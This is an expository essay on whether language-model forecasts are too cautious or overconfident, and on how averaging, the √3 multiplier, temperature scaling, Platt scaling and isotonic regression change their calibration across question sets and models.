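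Suppose an event has a 50% chance beforehand, and two forecasters each see a different piece of evidence. Each piece points the right way 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated if they say 70% when their evidence points to "yes" and 30% when it points to "no".

Suppose two calibrated forecasters use independent evidence to predict events that happen half the time, and each always says either 70% or 30%. When both say 70%, their average is 70%, but the event happens in 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84% of such cases because two independent pieces of evidence point to "yes". When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is correct. The average is therefore too cautious even though neither forecaster hedges, and doubling its log odds corrects it here.

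If both forecasters had read the same article, their average of 70% would already be correct, and a multiplier of √3 would raise it to an overconfident 81%. The right multiplier therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. A single calibrated forecast needs no multiplier.

Baron and colleagues also point out that the probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so random errors near either end pull the mean toward 50%. The median avoids this if errors are equally likely in either direction. In the AIA data, the median of the ten forecasts scored almost the same as the mean (0.1138 and 0.1140), so the limits of the scale can't explain much of the caution.

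Different language models seem to contribute different information or make independent errors. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares averaged pairs of models with single models whose probabilities were corrected by a fitted slope and intercept. The best corrected model among the weaker members of the pairs matched or beat the best pair in only two of 16 comparisons. If averaging had helped only by changing the overall level or spread of the probabilities, correcting a single model should have worked about as well.

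### How much of the caution was in single forecasts?

Alur and colleagues attribute the caution to hedging by the model itself and give two examples from o3's reasoning. In one, the model estimated a chance above 99% that a swimming world record would survive any given week. It settled on 98%, then lowered that to 97% to "hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". The model clearly hedged here, but correcting for it would barely change the Brier score.

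The other example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over the following month, and the index rose. But the model had found that such rises happen about 61% of the time, so 60% was a reasonable forecast, and a single outcome can't show that it was too low.

A direct test would apply the √3 correction to single runs as well as to the ten-run average. Alur and colleagues report it only for combined forecasts. Their other results do allow a rough estimate of how much caution averaging added, because forecasters with different information must sometimes disagree. If each single forecast is calibrated, a straight line fitted to the averages on the ordinary probability scale has:

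slope = variance of single forecasts ÷ variance of averages

In the example with two forecasters, the slope is 0.04 ÷ 0.0232 = 1.72. A slope of 1 would mean that averaging had added no caution.

For the AIA system, a single forecast scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140. Averaging also reduced the variance of the forecasts by this difference, 0.0042, since both reductions equal the average squared distance between the runs and their mean. Suppose the averages were spread evenly from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points, with a variance of 0.067. The slope for the averages would then have been about 1.06 if the single forecasts were calibrated, or about 1.32 if √3 was the right correction for the averages.

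On these assumptions, disagreement among the runs accounts for only about a fifth of the caution, and most of the caution was already in the single forecasts. Elsewhere the paper reports a score of 0.1199 for a single forecast, and using that score would raise the slope due to averaging to only 1.09. The estimate depends on how spread out the forecasts were, and a test on single runs would be more reliable.

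The AIA data can't show why o3 hedged. Alur and colleagues suggest training on human feedback as the likely cause, but they don't compare the model with a version without that training. They found that changes to the prompt were mostly ineffective at reducing hedging.

The explanation fits poorly with the mechanisms described earlier, in which reinforcement learning concentrates token probabilities and reward models favor high stated confidence. But those mechanisms concern a model's confidence in its own answer, and giving cautious probabilities for future events may be a separate behavior.

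### The same correction made GPT-5.1 less accurate

Yuan and colleagues later tried √3 on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search. One of them, Alur, also worked on the AIA Forecaster. They used ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026: 243 from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as stock prices and economic statistics.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.1517 |
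| Single run, log odds multiplied by √3 | 0.1542 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1417 |

The appendix once calls the corrected forecast an average, but its score before correction matches that of a single run. The paper reports neither a significance test for the rise from 0.1517 to 0.1542 nor the effect of applying √3 to the ten-run average. The effect on the average would show more clearly whether the AIA finding holds for a newer model.

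GPT-5.1's single forecasts may still have been too cautious despite the rise. For forecasts between 60% and 90%, √3 improves the Brier score only if the slope is above roughly 1.2 to 1.4, depending on the forecast. With a slope of 1.1, the forecasts would be too cautious, but √3 would overcorrect them.

The size of the rise fits this possibility. If the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the √3 correction would have raised the score by about 0.008, but it rose by 0.0025. The forecasts may have been slightly cautious, or many may have been close to 0% or 100%, where the correction has little effect.

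Random error could also have hidden some caution, because it makes forecasts look too extreme. Averaging ten runs lowered the Brier score by 0.0100 for GPT-5.1 and 0.0042 for o3, so GPT-5.1's runs were noisier. Its reduction corresponds to a typical variation of about 10 percentage points between runs on the same question.

The model also gave inconsistent forecasts when asked separately about an event and its opposite. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs reduced this error to about 11 points.

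An invented set of forecasts shows how much such noise could matter. Suppose the averages are spread evenly from 10% to 90% and √3 is exactly the right correction for them. Applying it to the averages lowers the Brier score by 0.008. If each single forecast is randomly 10 points above or below its average, applying √3 to single forecasts lowers the score by 0.004. The noise in this example halves the benefit but doesn't make the correction harmful, so the model or the questions probably differed too.

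One difference between the tests is their mix of questions. Prediction markets supplied 76 of the 498 AIA questions, or 15%, but Yuan and colleagues give their market questions half the total weight. A correction that helps on dataset questions and hurts on market questions could therefore look good in the first test and bad in the second. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each source its own shift.

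The prompt may also have affected GPT-5.1's forecasts. It included a warning that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have made the model more cautious. This makes the failure of √3 more surprising.

### KalshiBench and a misread number

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that five models were overconfident in their forecasts. The test, KalshiBench, used 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and then gave a number from 0 to 100.

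The prompt defined this number as the probability of "yes", but it also told the models that they should be right about 70% of the time when they are 70% confident. Some models apparently gave their confidence in their own answer instead. This mistake is easy to spot because a "no" answer should come with a number below 50.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
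|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 |

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. Nel still treats its numbers as probabilities of "yes". If the model was 95% sure that an event wouldn't happen, and it didn't, Nel counts this as a failed 95% forecast of "yes".

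In the reliability data, the column labeled "accuracy" is the share of events that happened, not the share of answers that were right. For GPT-5.2, the bins add up to 121, the number of events that happened, while the model got 196 answers right.

The claim that GPT-5.2 was right only 33.7% of the time at confidences above 90% is therefore unreliable, as are its ECE of 39.5 points and its Brier score of 0.433. The conclusion that longer reasoning makes calibration worse is also unreliable, because it rests mainly on that ECE. The same problem affects the results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen to a lesser degree.

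Average confidence is more reliable because the calculation converts numbers below 50 into confidence in "no", so the result is the same whichever way a model interpreted the instruction. By this measure, four models were overconfident by 9 to 16 points, each by more than three standard errors. Claude's gap of 4.5 points is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-5.2 was not the most overconfident model.

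Claude's reliability diagram is also usable because its numbers mostly match its answers, though at least 14 of its "no" answers came with a number of 50 or more. Seven of the 36 events it gave less than 10% happened, as did 14 of the 20 it gave more than 90%. A line fitted to its ten bins has a slope of about 0.5 (95% interval 0.3 to 0.7) and an intercept of about −0.3. These forecasts were too extreme rather than too cautious, and multiplying their log odds by √3 would have made them worse.

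Nel suggests that training on human feedback makes models overconfident, while Alur and colleagues suggest that it makes them hedge. Neither paper tests its explanation.

### Do the results contradict each other?

The three tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the direction of the error.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Nel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 | GPT-5.1 | Five models |
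| Questions | ForecastBench, 15% from markets | ForecastBench, markets given half the weight | Kalshi |
| News search | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Forecast | Average of ten runs | Single run | Single run |
| Measure | Effect of √3 on event probabilities | Effect of √3 on event probabilities | Confidence in the chosen answer minus accuracy |
| Result | Too cautious | √3 was too strong | Overconfident |

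The choice of probability scale explains little of the disagreement, because hedging on the event scale would normally appear as underconfidence in the chosen answer, and Claude's KalshiBench forecasts were too extreme on the event scale as well. The use of single runs explains some of the disagreement, because single runs contain more random error than averages do.

News search probably matters more. Alur and colleagues ran their system on current prediction markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it.

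Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25, and a forecaster can do worse than that only if, at some confidence levels, it is right less often than its confidence implies. Without search, the system scored worse than 0.25, so it must have been overconfident at some levels. The final √3 step, if it was used, would have made these errors larger. With only 64 markets, a few related surprises could also have made the score considerably worse.

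Lack of news doesn't always worsen forecasts so much. On ForecastBench, the system scored 0.1230 without search and 0.1140 with it, before any correction. Many of those questions ask whether a price or statistic will rise, and past frequencies help answer them. On questions about current politics or company decisions, a model without news may make confident forecasts from outdated information.

These results are compatible with a model that is too cautious when it has good evidence and too confident when it doesn't. To test this, researchers could have one model forecast the same questions with and without search, and report the slope for both single runs and averages. The best multipliers for o3 and GPT-5.1, which both date from 2025, may not suit newer models.

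Other work also leaves open whether language models are too cautious or overconfident when they forecast. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, though the title calls such cases rare. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, report that models trained specifically for forecasting can be accurate yet poorly calibrated. A comment on the paper's Hugging Face page describes the miscalibration as overconfidence.

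*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested agents based on Gemini, Grok, ChatGPT and Claude on the tournament's 104 matches. All four were underconfident in the result they gave the highest probability, and their ECE ranged from 6.8 points for Gemini to 11.6 for Claude.

With 104 matches, the standard error of the overall gap is up to 4.9 points. If all of each model's ECE came from underconfidence, Claude's result would be significant by itself but Gemini's wouldn't. The agents also mostly picked the same results, so their errors aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Favorites won more often than betting odds implied, so even bookmakers' probabilities would have looked too cautious in this tournament. A $100 bet on the favorite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041.

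## Can one correction remove the bias?

Users can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. One such correction, the fixed √3 multiplier, improved one forecasting system's averages but made another model's single forecasts worse. A correction fitted to a model's own record of right and wrong answers should do better, and its performance on new questions also shows whether the bias was uniform.

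### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number T, called the temperature:

corrected log odds = log odds ÷ T

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by the temperature. At 90% confidence the log odds are 2.2, and a temperature of 2 halves them to 1.1, which is 75% confidence. Temperatures above 1 move probabilities toward 50%, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it. Multiplying the log odds by √3 is the same as using a temperature of 0.58.

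Platt scaling adds an intercept:

corrected log odds = intercept + slope × log odds

With an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.5, the log odds of 2.2 become 0.6, and the corrected confidence is 65%. The same equation described the shape of a reliability curve earlier, but here its result replaces the model's original confidence. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with the intercept fixed at zero.

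| Original confidence | Temperature of 2 | Intercept −0.5, slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 60% | 48% |
| 90% | 75% | 65% |
| 99% | 91% | 86% |

No temperature can move a probability across 50%. This matters for weak models that state high confidence, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows with 11 open-weight models. Gemma 3 1B answered 25.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 68.7 points. If every confidence starts above 50%, a temperature can at best lower them all to just above 50%, which leaves an error of at least 24.5 points. The fitted temperature left an ECE of 26.2 points, and Platt scaling left 3.0. With temperature scaling, eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set ended within about 3 points of this minimum.

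### Why a correction is also a test

A standard Platt fit makes average confidence equal accuracy on the answers used for fitting, whatever caused the original gap. Only new questions can test the correction:

1. Fit the intercept and slope on some of the questions.
2. Apply them unchanged to other questions from the same source, and then to questions from a different source.
3. Redraw the diagram and fit the line again. If the correction worked, the new intercept is near 0 and the new slope near 1.

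If the correction fails on new questions from the same source, either the fit had too little data or the curve has a shape that a straight line can't describe. If it works on those questions but fails on questions from another source, the bias depends on the questions.

Success on both doesn't quite prove a uniform bias, because Platt scaling can also repair a curve that crosses the diagonal. The crossing point is where

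log odds = intercept ÷ (1 − slope)

With an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.5, confidence equals accuracy at log-odds of −1, or 27%, and the model is overconfident above that level. With an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.6, they are equal at 78%, so the model is underconfident below that level and overconfident above it.

A slope near zero is another warning sign. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling to P(True) for a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K math word problems, ECE fell from 31.5 points to 1.6. But the slope was only 0.054, so a confidence of 90% became 64% and one of 99.9% became 70%. The correction replaced nearly every confidence with the model's overall accuracy of 65%.

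### A successful correction of Claude's forecasts

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested Platt scaling on forecasts of yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and Polymarket, a prediction market. They fitted it on 1,917 questions settled between April and July 2025 and tested it on 1,614 settled between August 2025 and January 2026. These are the results for the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 stated:

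| | Brier score | ECE (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 0.146 | 10.4 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 3.4 | 0.723 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.129 | 3.8 | 0.724 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 2.7 | 0.742 |

Platt scaling removed about two-thirds of the ECE on later questions. With ten bins and this many questions, chance alone would give a calibrated forecaster an ECE of up to about 2 points, so little real error may remain. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% also rose, from 79.9% to 82.7%. A correction that only made forecasts less extreme would leave each one on the same side of 50%, so Claude's errors must have included a shift in one direction.

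The AUC stayed the same because it depends only on the order of the forecasts, which Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change. Shen proves that, as a result, for any cut-off on the corrected scale, some cut-off on the original scale selects exactly the same answers. Someone who checks the least certain fifth of a model's answers by hand would therefore check the same ones before and after the correction.

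Some corrections do change how forecasts are ranked. Isotonic regression, the non-decreasing curve behind CORP diagrams, gives some different forecasts the same corrected value, which can change the AUC slightly. A fitted slope can also be negative, which reverses the order. Ma and colleagues got a negative slope for Qwen3 4B on SVAMP, an easy set of math problems where the model was right 94% of the time, leaving few errors to fit the slope to.

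Temperature scaling can also change how answers to different questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options and it acts on all their probabilities. Suppose a model gives the options of one question 62%, 19% and 19%, and those of another 60%, 40% and 0%. A temperature of 2 lowers the top answer to 47% on the first question and 55% on the second. The model still chooses the same options, but its confidence is now higher on the second question.

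Substantially improving the ranking of forecasts requires more information than the confidence itself. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator is a small language model that takes the question and the original forecast as input. It outputs a distribution over possible probabilities, and the average of that distribution is the new forecast. It was trained on both outcomes and human forecasts. Its higher AUC in the table suggests that the wording of a question helped it identify which of Claude's forecasts were reliable.

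### When the questions change

Dai and colleagues then applied the corrections fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. Platt scaling had lowered the ECE of Qwen3 32B from 11.1 to 7.9 points on the original sources, but on Kalshi it raised the ECE from 9.7 to 14.8, and isotonic regression raised it to 14.1. The model was right on 60.5% of the Kalshi questions, against 79.6% of the original ones, so a correction learned on the original questions didn't suit the new ones. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which takes the question into account, lowered the ECE on Kalshi to 5.9.

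Their version of Platt scaling also applies the slope to the probability itself instead of its log odds. No choice of slope and intercept in that formula leaves every forecast unchanged, which may be why the correction raised the ECE of an already well-calibrated forecasting model from 4.6 to 6.1 points. With log odds, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would have left the forecasts unchanged.

Ma and colleagues fitted a separate correction to P(True) on GSM8K, SVAMP and GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The fitted numbers show how the correction changes between question sets, and the last three columns show what an original 90% becomes after correction.

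| Model | Slopes on the three sets | GSM8K | SVAMP | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 to 0.57 | 84% | 83% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.61 to 0.79 | 92% | 89% | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 0.39 to 0.52 | 92% | 90% | 44% |

The two easier sets could almost share a correction, but GSM-Hard needs a very different one. The slopes are fairly similar, but the intercept is 2.2 to 2.9 lower on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K, which again reflects the hard-easy effect.

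### A separate offset for each source

If the slope is stable and the intercept isn't, one can keep a shared slope and give each source its own offset. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* does this for the nine sources of ForecastBench questions:

corrected log odds = intercept + slope × log odds + offset for the source

A penalty on the square of each source's offset keeps the offset close to zero when the source has few questions. In the paper, forecasts tended to be overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other statistics, so a single correction could not fully correct both.

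This is weak evidence that one language model errs in opposite directions, because the system's DBnomics forecasts came from a program that looks for similar cases in past data, not from a language model. An offset also can't fully correct overconfidence in the sense of probabilities that are too extreme. An offset of −0.5 turns 90% into 85%, but it also turns 10% into 6%, which is more extreme. Correcting differences in extremeness between sources would require a separate slope for each source.

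The measured benefits were small. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, ordinary Platt scaling raised the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), by 0.72 points, and adding the offsets raised it by 0.98. These gains roughly doubled on questions without a market price to guide the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the main model in the paper, showed no statistically clear overall improvement.

Even these tests may be too favorable, as the paper notes. It fitted each forecast's correction to all the other forecasts, which could include forecasts of the same question for a different date. If a statistic rises and stays high for three months, its outcome after 30 days reveals much of its outcome after 90. The paper therefore doesn't claim that the results carry over to unseen questions. A fairer test would fit each correction without any forecasts of the same question.

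### Corrections that overshoot

Ma and colleagues also tested how well corrections transfer. They fitted corrections to the token probabilities of the final answer, then applied them unchanged to another question set or another model. The table gives ECE in points, calculated by adding the reported changes to the original values. The last column shows ECE after fitting a temperature to the target itself.

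| Fitted on | Applied to | Before | Temperature | Isotonic | Own temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSM-Hard | 62 | 54 | 41 | 9 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM8K | 17 | 38 | 36 | 8 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM-Hard | 30 | 24 | 26 | 13 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM8K | 6 | 5 | 30 | 4 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 17 | 82 | 62 | 8 |
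| Llama, GSM-Hard | Qwen, GSM-Hard | 30 | 30 | 11 | 13 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | Llama, GSM-Hard | 62 | 30 | 10 | 9 |

Llama 3.1 8B was right on 82.4% of GSM8K, so overconfidence can account for at most 17.6 points of its ECE there. After the correction from GSM-Hard, its ECE was 38 points. At least 20 of those points must come from underconfidence that the correction created.

Applying the temperature from Qwen3 4B to Llama did far more damage. Llama's ECE on GSM8K was then 82.4 points, the same as its accuracy, which would happen if its corrected confidence were close to zero. Qwen's best temperature was 3.9, compared with 1.8 for Llama. A language model divides its probability among a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so too high a temperature can leave almost none for the chosen answer.

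The apparent improvement in the last row may have the same cause. Llama answered 35% of GSM-Hard correctly, so confidence near zero would give an ECE of about 35 points, much less than the original 62. A temperature that lowers ECE on a hard set may only have replaced overconfidence with underconfidence.

A correction can also overshoot when the questions stay the same. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan, 2023) measured this in classifiers of images and short texts. For one small language model that classified tweets by sentiment, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 4.6 to 3.4 points, but a signed score changed from +0.052 (overconfident) to −0.084 (underconfident). Most reversals from temperature scaling were small, and methods that discourage high confidence during training produced larger ones.

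### When the prompt or the model changes

Another early failure involved in-context learning, where the prompt includes a few solved examples of the task. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that temperature scaling didn't repair the calibration of Llama 2 7B. When the model judged film reviews after seeing one example, its ECE was 22.3 points, and the best temperature lowered it only to 17.6.

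Scaling-binning worked better. It fits a correction, sorts the results into ten bins of equal size and replaces each result with the average of its bin. It lowered ECE to 0.7 points when fitted on prompts that also contained one example, but left 6.2 points when fitted on prompts without examples. So the right correction depended even on the number of examples in the prompt. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the binning from that of the fitted function.

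Corrections to stated confidence also transfer poorly between tasks. For Qwen2.5 7B, Shen found a best temperature of 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. These temperatures would leave a stated 95% at 95% on ARC-Challenge but lower it to 58% on TruthfulQA. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set that a temperature could correct, the average ECE was 15.7 points with one shared temperature, 15.5 with one for each question set, and 7.2 with one for each combination. Shen concludes that knowing the model matters more than knowing the task, but the comparison does not include using one temperature per model across both tasks. The Qwen results suggest that this would also fit badly. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes fitted temperatures as specific to their dataset, and proposes training the model and its temperature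 together so that one value suits more tasks.

A more accurate version of a model can need a new correction even if it states the same confidence as before. In Shen's tests, every model's median stated confidence was between 80% and 100%, while accuracy rose with model size. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5 3B was right 75% of the time but stated about 98% confidence on average. The 14B version was right 92% of the time and was already well calibrated. Applying the smaller model's correction to it would lower its confidence to roughly 75%, making it underconfident by about 17 points.

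### How many labeled answers are enough?

The size of the bias largely determines how many answers are needed to fit a correction. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is 11 points with 50 answers, 5.5 with 200 and 2.5 with 1,000. A correction can't set the overall level of confidence more precisely than this. A correction fitted to 50 answers can remove most of a 30-point bias, but it could easily make a 5-point bias worse.

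Ma and colleagues found that just 50 labeled answers helped considerably, especially on GSM-Hard, where the errors were large. They point out that a small sample from an easy set contains few wrong answers, which makes overconfidence hard to measure. Shen fitted corrections on 200 answers, and Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of 22 cases. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on ARC-Challenge, where ECE rose from 2.3 to 3.3 points because there was almost no error to remove.

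A slope needs more data than an intercept. In the earlier example, 500 answers gave a slope of 0.85 with an interval from 0.60 to 1.10. With 50 answers, the interval would run from about 0 to 1.6, so the fit could flatten the confidence completely or make it more extreme. Fitting one number is safer with so few answers. A temperature suits probabilities that are too extreme on both sides of 50%, and an intercept suits probabilities that are shifted in one direction or a model that is often right less than half the time. It is also possible to fit both the slope and the intercept but pull them toward 1 and 0, as *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) does.

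Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it can also fit random noise. If the ten most confident answers in the fitting data are all right, it assigns 100% confidence to every future answer at that level, even though ten right answers out of ten are compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. *Beyond ECE* (2026) found this kind of problem when correcting XGBoost, a program based on decision trees. By the paper's measure of confident errors, 11 of 15 datasets were risky after isotonic regression, compared with 6 before any correction and 3 after Platt scaling. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found isotonic regression unstable on small sets of language-model answers. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression had about as good an ECE as Platt scaling, but it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to five, which leaves fewer possible cut-offs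 for deciding which answers to check.

The risk shrinks with more data. Dai and colleagues fitted the methods on 1,917 questions, and isotonic regression gave a lower ECE than their version of Platt scaling for three of the four general-purpose models in their main comparison. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which also had large training sets, the two methods differed by only 1 to 3 points, and temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

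These results favor fitting a single parameter with a few dozen answers, Platt scaling with a few hundred, and isotonic regression only with about a thousand or more. Even then, isotonic regression is worth using only if it clearly beats Platt scaling on held-out questions.
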